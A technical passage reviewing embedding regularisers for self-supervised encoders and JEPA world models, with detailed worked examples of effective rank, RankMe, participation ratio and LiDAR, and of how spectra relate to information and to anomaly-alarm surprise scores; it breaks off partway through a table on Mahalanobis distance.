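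Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, reaches the same target from information theory. An ideal embedding records only the probabilities of $K$ possible outcomes for each input. Without knowledge of the task, the least committal assumption is that all lists of $K$ probabilities are equally likely. To sample these lists uniformly, one can draw $K$ independent, identically distributed exponential variables and divide each by their sum. Each exponential variable can be generated by summing the squares of two independent standard normals, so an isotropic Gaussian in $2K$ dimensions can generate the uniform distribution. Domb interprets SIGReg, which targets a Gaussian directly, as a relaxation of this uniformity requirement.

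The main objection, from *UR-JEPA* (Le, 2026), is that forcing low-dimensional data to fill every direction of the embedding space equally contradicts the reason for learning a compact representation. Natural images are widely thought to lie near a surface of few dimensions within the space of all images. Estimates for ImageNet representations run from about 25 to 50 dimensions, in embeddings with hundreds of coordinates. UR-JEPA instead trains the embeddings to look $n$-dimensional at small scales, where the designer chooses $n$.

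These positions conflict less than they seem to. The dimension of Domb's Gaussian depends on the number of outcomes that matter, whereas SIGReg fills all of the projector's coordinates, however many there are. If the projector has far more coordinates than the data need, Le's objection applies, and Domb's derivation does not answer it.

The accuracy results do not settle which method is better. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 32-number embeddings, UR-JEPA reached 91.4% and LeJEPA 90.6%. With 16 numbers they tied at 91.3%. On galaxy images, UR-JEPA's lead of 0.4 points was within the variation between training runs. UR-JEPA can also collapse, as it did on the ten-class task with $n$ set to 4, where accuracy fell to 28%.

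The spectra, however, were very different. Le found that LeJEPA's largest eigenvalue was at most 3.6 times its smallest, while UR-JEPA's spectrum dropped by four to five orders of magnitude after about 20 to 25 of the 32 directions. So a steep drop can be the intended result of training, and an operator needs to know which regulariser produced it before treating it as damage.

Nicollier and colleagues prefer a third target, a uniform distribution on a sphere, because a Gaussian is denser near its centre, which skews the neighbourhoods that nearest-neighbour methods rely on. Their model gained 1.8 points over its baseline in linear probing on ImageNet and more than six in a texture-retrieval test. This choice of target hardly matters for effective rank, because a uniform distribution on a sphere also has equal variance in every direction.

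### A degraded encoder behind the projector

These regularisers usually act on the projector's output. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *SADL* how the encoder can still deteriorate. They trained LeWorldModel and INTACT, a related model that outputs actions directly without a search, on PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube.

The projector in these models contains batch normalisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If you add the same vector to every encoder output in the batch, the projector's output does not change, so no loss computed after the projector can produce a gradient that would remove that vector.

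At initialisation, nearly all the energy (mean squared size) of the encoder's output comes from the vector shared by all inputs, and differences between inputs make up about 0.01%. After one epoch (one pass through the data) with a regulariser on the projector, those differences make up 3–5% of the energy at the encoder and 30–42% at the projector. They also lie in few directions, with an effective rank of about 15 at the encoder and 20 at the projector.

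A shared vector removes no information by itself, since planners and alarms use only the differences between embeddings. Problems arise if those differences become too small or too few. The models train partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers just above 1 are almost 0.8% apart. Variation with 0.01% of the energy is about 1% of the shared vector's size, or roughly one step of that format. Rounding may therefore be part of the problem, which is consistent with the paper's finding that two implementations of the same attention calculation, Flash and MATH, gave different training outcomes. In one run, the first detectable difference was a gradient discrepancy of about $10^{-8}$.

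Sun and colleagues call a run collapsed if differences between inputs have less than 5% of the encoder's energy after two epochs, and degraded if they have between 5% and 50%. Their remedy, SADL, adds a loss directly on the encoder:

$$\mathcal{S} = \left[\log\frac{q}{k}\right]_+^2 .$$

The "demand" $q$ scores how much the projector's output already varies and how well it satisfies its regulariser. The "supply" $k$ is the lower of two scores. The first measures how much the encoder's output varies relative to its total energy, which includes the shared vector, and the second measures how much of that variation reaches the projector's output. The subscript plus means that the loss is zero when supply meets demand. The table gives the LeWorldModel results with Flash attention after one epoch, except for the last column, which counts collapsed runs after two epochs.

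| Training | Variation at encoder | Effective rank, encoder / projector | Latent error | Planning success | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | below 0.01% | 69.4 / 65.3 | 6.38 | 24.1% | 10 of 10 |
| SIGReg | 3.3% | 14.5 / 18.5 | 1.00 | 31.9% | 5 of 10 |
| SIGReg and SADL | 98.6% | 52.7 / 53.3 | 0.017 | 65.0% | 0 of 10 |

The fall from 50% to 0% is specific to Flash attention. With MATH attention, SIGReg alone gave ten degraded runs and no collapsed ones. Much of the gain in planning also comes from faster learning. With MATH attention, SIGReg alone reached 65.2% after five epochs and 68.5% after ten, while SADL reached 70.6% after five.

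The evidence for constraining the encoder itself seems stronger than the evidence for SADL's particular formula. A plain variance and covariance penalty on the encoder's output prevented collapse in all 15 INTACT runs that used it and reached 94.8% success at its best weight, against 95.4% for SADL. With SADL in place, the choice of target still mattered, but less than whether the encoder could meet it. With LeWorldModel, a spherical target gave 75.3% after one epoch, four Gaussian targets gave 70.3% to 74.4%, and one based on a heavy-tailed distribution gave 62.8%.

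SADL was less reliable as a repair. Sun and colleagues resumed training from four damaged LeWorldModel checkpoints with SADL at the default weight. Compared with continuing without SADL, success changed by +21.7, +11.2, +1.6 and −1.7 points. If the encoder's output is exactly constant, the SADL loss has no gradient and cannot restart learning. The argument about the shared vector holds only for projectors with batch normalisation, and the experiments used small networks.

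Checking the projector's output would often reveal collapse in the encoder. Across 37 runs, the effective ranks at the encoder and the projector had a correlation of 0.993. But Sun and colleagues also tracked 40 combinations of run and task under SIGReg with Flash attention. In nine of them, the effective rank of a deep encoder layer fell below a quarter of its peak, while that of the projector's output never did. The projector's rank did not fall first in any combination.

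In one INTACT run with a regulariser called VISReg, control success fell from 55.7% after the first epoch to 24.8% after the fifth. Over the same period, the encoder's effective rank fell from 13.7 to 6.6, and the average cosine similarity between its outputs for different inputs rose from 0.91 to 0.997. This single run does not prove that the fall in rank caused the fall in success.

Min and colleagues found tiny latent errors when they removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments the collapsed runs had errors hundreds of times larger than the healthy ones. Sun and colleagues trained on four tasks at once and measured after one epoch, which may explain part of the difference. Because collapsed models can have very small or very large errors, one cannot recognise them by the size of the error.

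Effective rank alone would have been no better. The ten runs without a regulariser had the highest effective ranks in the table, because the little variation left in their embeddings was mostly rounding noise, which spreads over many directions.

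## How are effective rank and related measures computed?

Computing an effective rank takes a few lines of code, but papers use the name for different formulas and apply them to differently prepared embeddings. As a result, one research group can report a rank of 1 and another a rank of 120 for the same layer of the same model. All versions start from the embedding spectrum and differ only in the last two steps.

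### The procedure

1. Fix a probe set, a collection of inputs that the model did not train on, such as 10,000 video frames. Reuse the same inputs for every checkpoint, so that any change in the result comes from the model.
2. Run the inputs through the network and store one embedding per input. They form a matrix $Z$ with $N$ rows, one for each input, and $d$ columns, one for each coordinate.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row.
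4. Take the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the centred matrix. Each one measures the spread of the embeddings along one principal direction, and its square is $N$ times the covariance eigenvalue: $\sigma_k^2 = N\lambda_k$.
5. Divide by the sum to get shares, either of the eigenvalues, $q_k = \lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$, or of the singular values, $p_k = \sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$.
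6. Condense the shares into one number.

With a large probe set, it is easier to build the $d \times d$ covariance matrix batch by batch and take its eigenvalues. For 192 coordinates and 10,000 frames, this needs about 370 million multiplications, far fewer than running the encoder. The sums should use 64-bit numbers even if the network runs in 16 bits, because rounding errors add small variances in many directions, which raises the rank.

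### Measures based on eigenvalues

The simplest method counts the eigenvalues above zero. Rounding makes almost all of them positive, so software counts only the singular values above a threshold. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) quotes a common rule that, with 25,600 samples and 32-bit numbers, counts singular values above about 0.26% of the largest. An embedding's singular values can all exceed this threshold even when a few directions hold nearly all the variance, which de Melo Costa and colleagues call "soft collapse". The smooth measures below are meant to detect it.

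The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big).$$

If $m$ directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, each of the $m$ shares is $1/m$, the entropy is $\ln m$ and the effective rank is $m$. Uneven shares can give an effective rank that is not a whole number.

The participation ratio, common in neuroscience, replaces the entropy with a sum of squares:

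$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k q_k^2}.$$

The participation ratio can be computed without eigenvalues by squaring the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries and dividing by the sum of the squares of all its entries.

The stable rank divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue:

$$r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\sum_k\lambda_k}{\lambda_1}.$$

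Some papers call the same ratio NESum. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that the two are identical once the embeddings are centred.

The 95%-variance rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 95% of the variance:

$$k_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i \ge 0.95\sum_j\lambda_j\Big\}.$$

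The last eigenvalue measure, $\alpha$-ReQ, describes how steeply the spectrum falls instead of counting directions. It models the $i$-th eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$, as proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a straight line fitted to $\ln\lambda_i$ against $\ln i$ has slope $-\alpha$. A flat spectrum has $\alpha = 0$, and a larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions dominate.

### RankMe and its square root

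RankMe applies the entropy formula to singular values instead of eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Since $\sigma_k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, a direction with a hundredth of the variance of another still counts for a tenth as much in the sum. RankMe therefore gives weak directions much more weight than the effective rank does.

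Garrido and colleagues wanted to predict how well a linear classifier would work on the embeddings. This is a reason to give weak directions weight, because a linear classifier can multiply a weak coordinate by a large number. A surprise score based on squared distance doesn't rescale coordinates this way, so a direction with little variance adds little to the score unless an anomaly moves the embedding far along it. The eigenvalue measures are therefore a more natural description of the embeddings for an alarm, although neither kind of measure includes the prediction error.

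### One spectrum, five answers

Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates, and its covariance matrix has ten eigenvalues of 1 and ninety of 0.01. The total variance is 10.9, and the ten largest eigenvalues account for 92% of it.

With 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 90 weak ones of variance 0.01, the total variance is 10.9 and the stable rank is $10.9/1 = 10.9$. The participation ratio is $10.9^2/(10 + 90\times0.0001) = 11.9$. For the effective rank, each strong direction has a share of $0.0917$ and each weak one $0.000917$, so the entropy is 2.77 and its exponential is 15.9. The 95%-variance rank is 46, because the target is $0.95\times10.9 = 10.355$, the 10 strong directions supply 10, and 36 weak ones are needed to supply the remaining 0.355. RankMe uses the singular values, which are 1 and 0.1 and sum to 19. The entropy of their shares is 4.04 and its exponential is 56.6.

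A real network can produce a larger gap. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose internal vectors have 1,024 numbers. In a middle layer of the undamaged model, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. Language models often have a few coordinates with huge values, known as massive activations, so this concentration is not a sign of collapse. The table compares this layer with the worked spectrum. The layer's first two figures and its 95%-variance rank follow from the 99.5% share. Wang measured the other two, using the centred form of RankMe.

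| Measure | Worked spectrum, 100 coordinates | Middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, 1,024 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| Participation ratio | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Effective rank | 15.9 | 1.06 |
| 95%-variance rank | 46 | 1 |
| RankMe | 56.6 | 121 |

For centred embeddings, stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ RankMe. All four are equal only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. The 95%-variance rank has no fixed place in this order. For 100 equal eigenvalues, it is 95 and the other four measures are 100.

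The exponent of $\alpha$-ReQ depends on which eigenvalues the line is fitted to. Arputharaj and colleagues fit it from the tenth eigenvalue up to the one at 90% of the dimension. For the worked spectrum, that range gives $\alpha = 0.25$. Fitting all 100 eigenvalues gives 1.15, and starting at the eleventh gives 0, because every eigenvalue from there on is the same. A collapsed spectrum often has a step in it, and a spectrum with a step has no single slope. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law described uncollapsed embeddings well and collapsed ones badly, so $\alpha$-ReQ is least trustworthy for collapsed embeddings, where an operator would most want to use it.

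So a statement like "the effective rank is 57" can't be interpreted without its formula. The name alone doesn't identify the formula, because some authors call the singular-value version effective rank. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026), a study of text encoders, reports an "effective rank" of 384, computed with RankMe's formula, and a stable rank of 6.98 for the same embeddings.

Printed formulas also contain mistakes. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023) define RankMe without the exponential, which would turn 56.6 into 4.04, and omit the square on the numerator of the stable rank, which would make the result depend on the scale of the embeddings. Boukhari also gives a normalised entropy, the entropy divided by $\ln d$, of 0.765. At the stated width of 512, this implies an effective rank of about 118 instead of the reported 384, and no single width makes the two columns agree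 across the study's five tasks. Readers can catch such a discrepancy only when the paper states both the formula and the dimension.

### LiDAR: variation between inputs and between views

The measures above count all variation equally, so adding random noise to 50 of the embedding's coordinates would raise its score on each of them. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed LiDAR (linear discriminant analysis rank), a measure that discounts such noise.

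LiDAR needs several views of each input, meaning altered versions that ought to have similar embeddings, such as the same image with different parts hidden. Let $e(\tilde x)$ be the embedding of one view of input $x$, $\mu_x$ the average over all views of that input, and $\mu$ the average over all inputs. Two covariance matrices separate the kinds of variation:

$$\Sigma_b = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mu_x-\mu)(\mu_x-\mu)^\top\big],$$

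$$\Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[(e(\tilde x)-\mu_x)(e(\tilde x)-\mu_x)^\top\big] + \delta I .$$

$\Sigma_b$ describes how inputs differ from one another, and $\Sigma_w$ describes how views of one input differ. The small constant $\delta$, times the identity matrix $I$, ensures that $\Sigma_w$ has an inverse. LiDAR then divides the one kind of variation by the other,

$$\Sigma_{\text{LiDAR}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

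and applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the result.

Suppose the ten strong directions in the worked spectrum have a variance of 0.9 between inputs and 0.1 between views, a ratio of 9. If the ninety weak directions are pure noise, with no variance between inputs, their ratio is 0 and LiDAR is 10. If they are as reproducible as the strong ones, with a variance of 0.009 between inputs and 0.001 between views, their ratio is also 9 and LiDAR is 100. The covariance matrix of all the embeddings is the same in both cases, so no measure computed from its spectrum can distinguish them.

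LiDAR cannot exceed the number of inputs, because $\Sigma_b$ has at most that many independent directions. Thilak and colleagues found that 1,000 images with 50 views each were enough for I-JEPA, but VICReg, with its longer embeddings, needed 10,000 images with 10 views each.

The choice of views determines what LiDAR counts as noise, and Thilak and colleagues give this as a reason not to compare LiDAR values across training methods. The choice is harder for a world model such as LeWorldModel, whose training does not produce several views of a frame. Views that differ slightly in brightness or camera noise seem better than neighbouring frames, since an operator wants the alarm to ignore those differences anyway. If neighbouring frames were the views, LiDAR would treat quick changes in the scene as noise, and the alarm has to notice those changes.

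### Centring

The original RankMe formula uses the network's output matrix $Z$ without subtracting the mean. If all embeddings share a large constant vector, the uncentred matrix has an additional strong direction that does not reflect any difference between inputs.

If we add a constant vector of length 10 along one of the weak directions to every embedding in the worked example, the covariance matrix does not change, so every measure computed with centring stays the same. Without centring, the effective rank drops from 15.9 to 1.8 and RankMe from 56.6 to 26.5.

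The direction of a trend can also depend on centring. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B at 15 times the normal learning rate, starting from three healthy checkpoints. Centred RankMe fell in all three runs, by 4.7 to 16.4. Uncentred RankMe rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in two of them and fell by 1.5 in the third. According to Wang, whether an implementation centres is rarely reported.

Since a surprise score depends only on differences between embeddings, it makes sense to centre them before computing effective rank when judging an alarm. Uncentred effective rank is useful only because it falls to nearly 1 when the encoder's output is almost constant, as in the networks where Sun and colleagues found 99.99% of the energy in a shared vector at initialisation. But it also falls to nearly 1 for a healthy encoder with a large, harmless offset. Comparing the variance with the length of the mean vector also detects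 near-constant output and is easier to interpret.

Normalising each vector to a fixed length is a separate choice. It raised the effective rank of Wang's middle layer from 1.06 to 309 and its uncentred RankMe from 120 to 718. This makes the measure usable for language models. For an alarm, one should normalise only if the surprise score is also computed from normalised vectors, because otherwise the rank describes vectors that the score never uses.

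### Number of samples

With $N$ samples, at most $N-1$ directions can have nonzero variance after centring. A batch of 128 frames therefore cannot yield a rank above 127, even if the encoder uses all of its 192 coordinates equally. The estimate is still biased low when $N$ is well above the number of coordinates $d$, because a finite sample makes some directions look stronger than they are and others weaker.

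Random-matrix theory gives its size for a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in $d$ directions, the distribution that SIGReg aims for. The measured participation ratio is about $dN/(d+N)$. The measured effective rank is about $d\,e^{-d/2N}$ if $N$ is at least $d$, and otherwise the same expression with $N$ and $d$ exchanged. For $d = 192$, where both true values are 192, the results are:

| Samples | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
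|---|---|---|
| 128 | 77 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 161 | 174 |
| 10,000 | 188 | 190 |

Computing the rank on a single training batch of 128 frames could make a perfect encoder look as if it had lost half its directions. Using the same $N$ for every model removes only part of the problem, because the bias is larger for higher ranks. At 128 samples, true participation ratios of 192 and 50 would come out as about 77 and 36, so a nearly fourfold difference would look like a twofold one.

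Real embeddings need more samples than this when their spectra have long tails. Tsitsulin and colleagues took batches of 128 to 65,536 ImageNet embeddings and compared each measure with its value on the full training set. RankMe and the stable rank needed 16,384 samples to come within 5%, and the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) needed 65,536. $\alpha$-ReQ did not come within 5% at any size they tried. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final RankMe for 2,048-dimensional embeddings, and used 25,600 in their experiments.

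When data are scarce, a corrected version of the participation ratio may help. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derived one that removes much of the bias and recovered the known dimension on synthetic data.

These figures assume independent samples, but video frames are far from independent. Ten thousand frames from 20 recordings may contain little more variety than 20 frames if each recording barely changes. The number of separate recordings therefore matters as much as the number of frames.

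### Which vectors to measure

Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the projector's output. Arputharaj and colleagues computed it on the encoder's output, because public repositories usually omit the projector. Values from the two outputs are not comparable, even for the same network.

A projector can also raise the rank without adding information. In one of Garrido and colleagues' experiments, the encoder produced 2,048 numbers and the projector 8,192, and RankMe at the projector rose above 2,048. This can happen because a curved surface can extend into more directions than it has dimensions. A circle, for example, has one dimension because a single angle fixes any point on it, but its points vary in two directions. Garrido and colleagues capped RankMe at 2,048.

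For a surprise signal, the relevant vectors are the ones that the score compares. The encoder's output is also worth measuring, because measurements taken after the projector can miss damage there. The predictor's output needs its own measurement because the score compares two sets of vectors, which can be distributed very differently. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that, in one category of its data, a JEPA trained on graphs produced embeddings with an effective rank of about 47 but predictions with an effective rank of 1.97.

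Many JEPAs produce one embedding per image patch instead of one per frame, so researchers must decide whether to average them before computing effective rank. Averaging keeps what the patches have in common and shrinks whatever varies independently from patch to patch. In the graph model, the effective rank was 18.3 for individual nodes and 1.97 after averaging over groups of nodes.

Boukhari tried four ways of combining word embeddings into a sentence embedding. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gave the highest effective rank for both models in the study, and plain averaging gave the most compressed spectrum.

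If the surprise score sums errors over patches, the effective rank should be computed from the patch embeddings, not their average. An anomaly that affects one patch out of 256 shifts the average embedding by only 1/256 as much as it shifts that patch's embedding, so the spectrum of the averages gives little indication of whether the score could detect it. However, patches from the same frame resemble each other, so 256 of them provide fewer than 256 independent samples.

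### The make-up of the probe set

The rank describes the embeddings of particular inputs, so changing the inputs can change it as much as changing the model. When Garrido and colleagues applied ImageNet-trained models to other image collections, RankMe dropped by around 50%, but the number of singular values above a threshold hardly changed. The models still used the same directions, but some features were rarer in the new images, so their singular values were smaller.

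A mixed probe set can make the rank of a healthy model look low. Suppose two cameras each give a round cloud of embeddings with variance 1 in all 192 directions, but the centres of the clouds are 20 units apart. Either camera alone has a rank of 192 by all the measures except the 95%-variance rank. Combining equal numbers of frames from both leaves each camera's embeddings unchanged but adds a variance of 100 along the line between the centres. The stable rank falls to 2.9, the participation ratio to 8.2, the effective rank to 59 and RankMe to 179.

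An overall figure can also hide large differences between parts of the data. In the graph model, the rank after averaging was 1.97, but there was a 23-fold spread between categories. For an alarm, it makes sense to compute the rank for each camera or type of scene and within single episodes, as well as for all the data together.

Rank can be especially misleading when it is computed on training data. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) follows a JEPA trained on text. Shortly after step 9,340, the model's rank on held-out data collapsed to 1.57, while its rank on training data had inflated to between 494 and 545, which would have looked like a large improvement. For an alarm, the probe set should therefore be held-out footage of normal operation. Including anomalies would add directions to the cloud that the encoder may not normally use.

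### Scale

A nearly constant embedding can still have a high effective rank, as in the collapsed LeWorldModel. The other measures of the spectrum don't depend on scale either, because they all use shares or ratios. In the worked example, the effective rank is 15.9 whether the total variance is 10.9 or a billionth of that.

LiDAR is a partial exception because the constant $\delta$ does not shrink with the embeddings. If the variation between views falls far below $\delta$, the division no longer corrects for that variation. In the example with reproducible weak directions, LiDAR would then drop from 100 to 15.9. This drop is a side effect of a numerical safeguard, and $\delta$ is too arbitrary a threshold to test for shrinkage.

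Reporting the total variance $\sum_k\lambda_k$ beside the rank fixes this. Comparing the total variance with the squared length of the mean embedding shows whether the variation is large enough for the network's number format to represent accurately.

### What to report with a rank

A reader needs the following to interpret a rank or compare it with another:

- the formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, and the dimension $d$;
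- the number of samples and the number of separate episodes they come from;
- any centring or normalisation;
- the layer, and whether the rows are patches or averages over them;
- the source of the probe set, and whether the model trained on it;
- the total variance and the length of the mean vector;
- for LiDAR, the views, the number of views per input and the value of $\delta$.

A complete report for a hypothetical model could read "Effective rank 94 of 192 (entropy of covariance eigenvalues), projector output, centred, 10,000 held-out frames from 500 episodes, total variance 188, mean vector of length 0.4." Computing the same measure in the same way for an untrained network or an earlier working version makes the 94 easier to judge.

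Publishing the eigenvalues themselves is better still. For LeWorldModel, that would be 192 numbers per checkpoint, enough to calculate every measure here except LiDAR and uncentred RankMe.

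## What does an embedding's spectrum say about the information it holds?

An embedding direction with a hundredth of another's variance can carry almost as much information as the other or almost none, depending on how much noise there is in reading the embedding. No effective-rank formula includes this noise level, which is needed to relate the spectrum to information.

### A ceiling that depends on the noise

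Suppose a probe or an alarm receives $y = z + n$ instead of the embedding $z$ itself, where $n$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $s$ in every direction. The mutual information $I(z;y)$ is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the embedding. If the covariance matrix $C$ of the embeddings has eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, then

$$I(z;y) \;\le\; \sum_k \tfrac12 \log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_k}{s}\Big).$$

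This follows because the mutual information is the entropy of $y$ minus the entropy of the noise. The covariance matrix of $y$ is $C + sI$, so its entropy is at most that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. Subtracting the entropy of the Gaussian noise from this maximum gives the right-hand side, which the information reaches if and only if the embeddings are Gaussian. The same bound holds for information about anything in the scene, because the scene affects the reading only through $z$.

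The table applies the bound to the spectrum of ten eigenvalues of 1 and ninety of 0.01, whose effective rank is 15.9.

| Noise variance $s$ | Ten strong directions | Ninety weak directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.8 bits | 155.7 bits | 205.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 17.3 bits | 6.2 bits | 23.5 bits |
| 1 | 5.0 bits | 0.6 bits | 5.6 bits |

The weak directions can hold three quarters of the information when there is little noise, but only about a quarter when the noise variance is 0.1. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes the general pattern. A direction whose variance $\lambda$ is well below the noise variance $s$ adds information in proportion to its signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda/s$, while the information from a direction well above the noise grows only logarithmically with that ratio. At $s = 0.001$, a strong direction has 100 times the variance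 of a weak one but less than three times the information.

A low effective rank therefore means different things at different noise levels. Suppose we count a direction with variance $\lambda$ as $\lambda/(\lambda+s)$, which is close to 1 if the variance is far above the noise level $s$ and close to 0 if it is far below. These values sum to 17.3 at $s = 0.1$, near the effective rank of 15.9, but to 91.8 at $s = 0.001$. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) makes a related point, that the choice of formula for effective dimension determines how strongly the small values count.

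The bound does give a reason to prefer a flat spectrum. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) prove in *Compositional Objectives* that, for a fixed total of the eigenvalues, a sum of this form is largest when they are all equal. Spreading the same total variance of 10.9 evenly over 100 directions would raise the bound at $s = 0.001$ from 205.5 to 339 bits. The total also matters. If all the original eigenvalues shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the noise stays at 0.001, the bound drops to 5.6 bits, but the effective rank does not change because it ignores scale.

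### Choosing the noise level

A trained encoder has no noise of this kind, since the same frame always produces the same embedding. With $s = 0$ the bound is infinite for any spectrum with a positive eigenvalue, because a single real number could in principle store a whole video in its digits. Anyone who uses the bound therefore has to decide what to treat as noise. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, describe the assumption that networks are random as unrealistic and derive information quantities for deterministic networks instead.

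Rounding in the number format sets the lowest sensible noise level. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) treat each neuron's output as a task-relevant signal plus an approximation error, and use the error as the noise. For a surprise signal, the natural choice of noise is the prediction error on normal footage, because an anomaly has to stand out against that error.

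That error usually differs between directions, so each eigenvalue needs its own noise variance. If the prediction error is 1% of the variance in every direction, each direction, weak or strong, contributes up to 3.3 bits, and the ceiling for all 100 is 333 bits. The embedding spectrum does not include the prediction errors, so it can't determine the ceiling that matters for an alarm.

The ceiling also depends on the noise being Gaussian. According to *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), the Gaussian formula is only a lower bound on capacity if the noise has the same variance but a different distribution. As an extreme case, suppose the noise is always exactly +0.1 or −0.1 and an embedding coordinate stays strictly between those values. The sign of the reading then reveals the noise, so subtracting it recovers the coordinate exactly.

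### Identical embeddings, different information

Even a correct upper bound limits only how much information an embedding holds, not what that information is about. For example, suppose a camera watches a warehouse aisle. Encoder A has a coordinate $h$ that records how far a forklift is from the pedestrian lane, rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution. Its other coordinates are independent of $h$, as they are when SIGReg reaches its target.

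Encoder B is the same, except that it replaces $h$ with a coordinate $b$ that encodes the shade of the concrete floor. The shade is constant within a recording but varies between recordings. The coordinate $b$ also follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of the other coordinates.

Over all the footage, the embeddings of A and B have exactly the same distribution, so rank, spectrum, SIGReg and any other normality test give the same result for both, apart from sampling error. But B's embeddings contain no information about the forklift's distance from the lane. If the forklift swerves into the lane, A's embedding changes, while B's embedding and surprise score stay the same.

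Training would even favour B, because the regulariser scores both encoders equally and B has the lower prediction error. A predictor can forecast an unchanging floor without error, but some error remains when it forecasts a moving forklift.

Because $b$ stays constant within each recording, the order of the frames could distinguish B from the other encoder. This would fail if B instead recorded the position of a second forklift, behind a fence, that moves with the same statistics as the first. The sequences of embeddings would then have the same distribution for both encoders, and so would the prediction errors on normal footage. Only a comparison with what happened in the scene can separate the two encoders.

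Vivekananda and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Let $t$, $a$ and $b$ be independent coin flips with values ±1, and let the task be to recover $t$. One encoder outputs $(t, a)/\sqrt2$ and the other $(a, b)/\sqrt2$. Both outputs have covariance matrix $\tfrac12 I$, so both spectra are flat. A linear classifier recovers $t$ every time from the first encoder's output but does no better than guessing from the second's.

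Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, prove a stronger result about text, in which the prediction term is also at its minimum. Take two altered copies of a sentence, each containing the full sentence, some noise of its own, and a shared random Gaussian vector $U$. An encoder that outputs only $U$ gives both copies the same embedding, which is exactly isotropic and Gaussian. This embedding contains no information about the sentence, even though the sentence can be recovered perfectly from either copy. Real text is finite, so its embeddings can't be exactly Gaussian, but the proof extends to embeddings arbitrarily close to Gaussian.

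They also identify a condition that rules out this total loss: one of the copies must contain only the sentence. Perfect agreement then forces the embedding to depend on the sentence alone, so an embedding that varies at all must carry some information about it, though different sentences may still have the same embedding. Camera frames always include a background, so a video alarm doesn't meet this condition.

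Trained models can come close to the counterexample. Two of Santoso and colleagues' text models had effective ranks of 15.76 and 15.82, but the first matched altered sentences to the originals in 13.5% of cases and the second in 98.8%.

In practice, a normality test may also fail to detect missing dimensions. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) started with batches of embeddings that spanned only 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them by gradient descent to satisfy SIGReg. The test then accepted 90% of the batches as isotropic Gaussian samples, and it rejected such batches reliably only at the large batch size of 1,024 embeddings. Effective rank would have revealed the missing dimensions in every batch, because it can't exceed 32 for any of them. So effective rank is worth computing even for a model trained with SIGReg, although it wouldn't help with the warehouse.

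### Information that a fixed score cannot reach

An embedding can also retain all the information and still make some of it hard to use. Santoso and colleagues show this with ridge regression on embeddings with two directions. They changed the variances from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8), which raised the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. The error rose from 0.128 to 0.207 when the target lay in the higher-variance direction, and fell from 0.694 to 0.309 when it lay in the lower-variance one.

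No information was lost in either case, since the rescaling can be undone exactly. The difference comes from the fixed penalty on large weights and vanishes as the penalty goes to zero. A surprise score based on squared Euclidean distance cannot reweight directions at all, so it matters whether the event of interest moves the embedding along a strong or a weak direction.

### Mahalanobis distance

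The standard way to reweight the directions is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud in units of the cloud's own spread. Its square is

$$M^2 = (z-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_k \frac{y_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the normal embeddings and $y_k$ is the component of $z-\mu$ along principal direction $k$. Dividing by the eigenvalue turns each component into a number of standard deviations.

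The example spectrum has a standard deviation of 1 along a strong direction and 0.1 along a weak one. The table shows how much an anomaly raises the average score, in standard deviations of the score on anomaly-free Gaussian data.

| Shift caused by the anomaly | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 along a weak direction | 0.06 | 1.77 |
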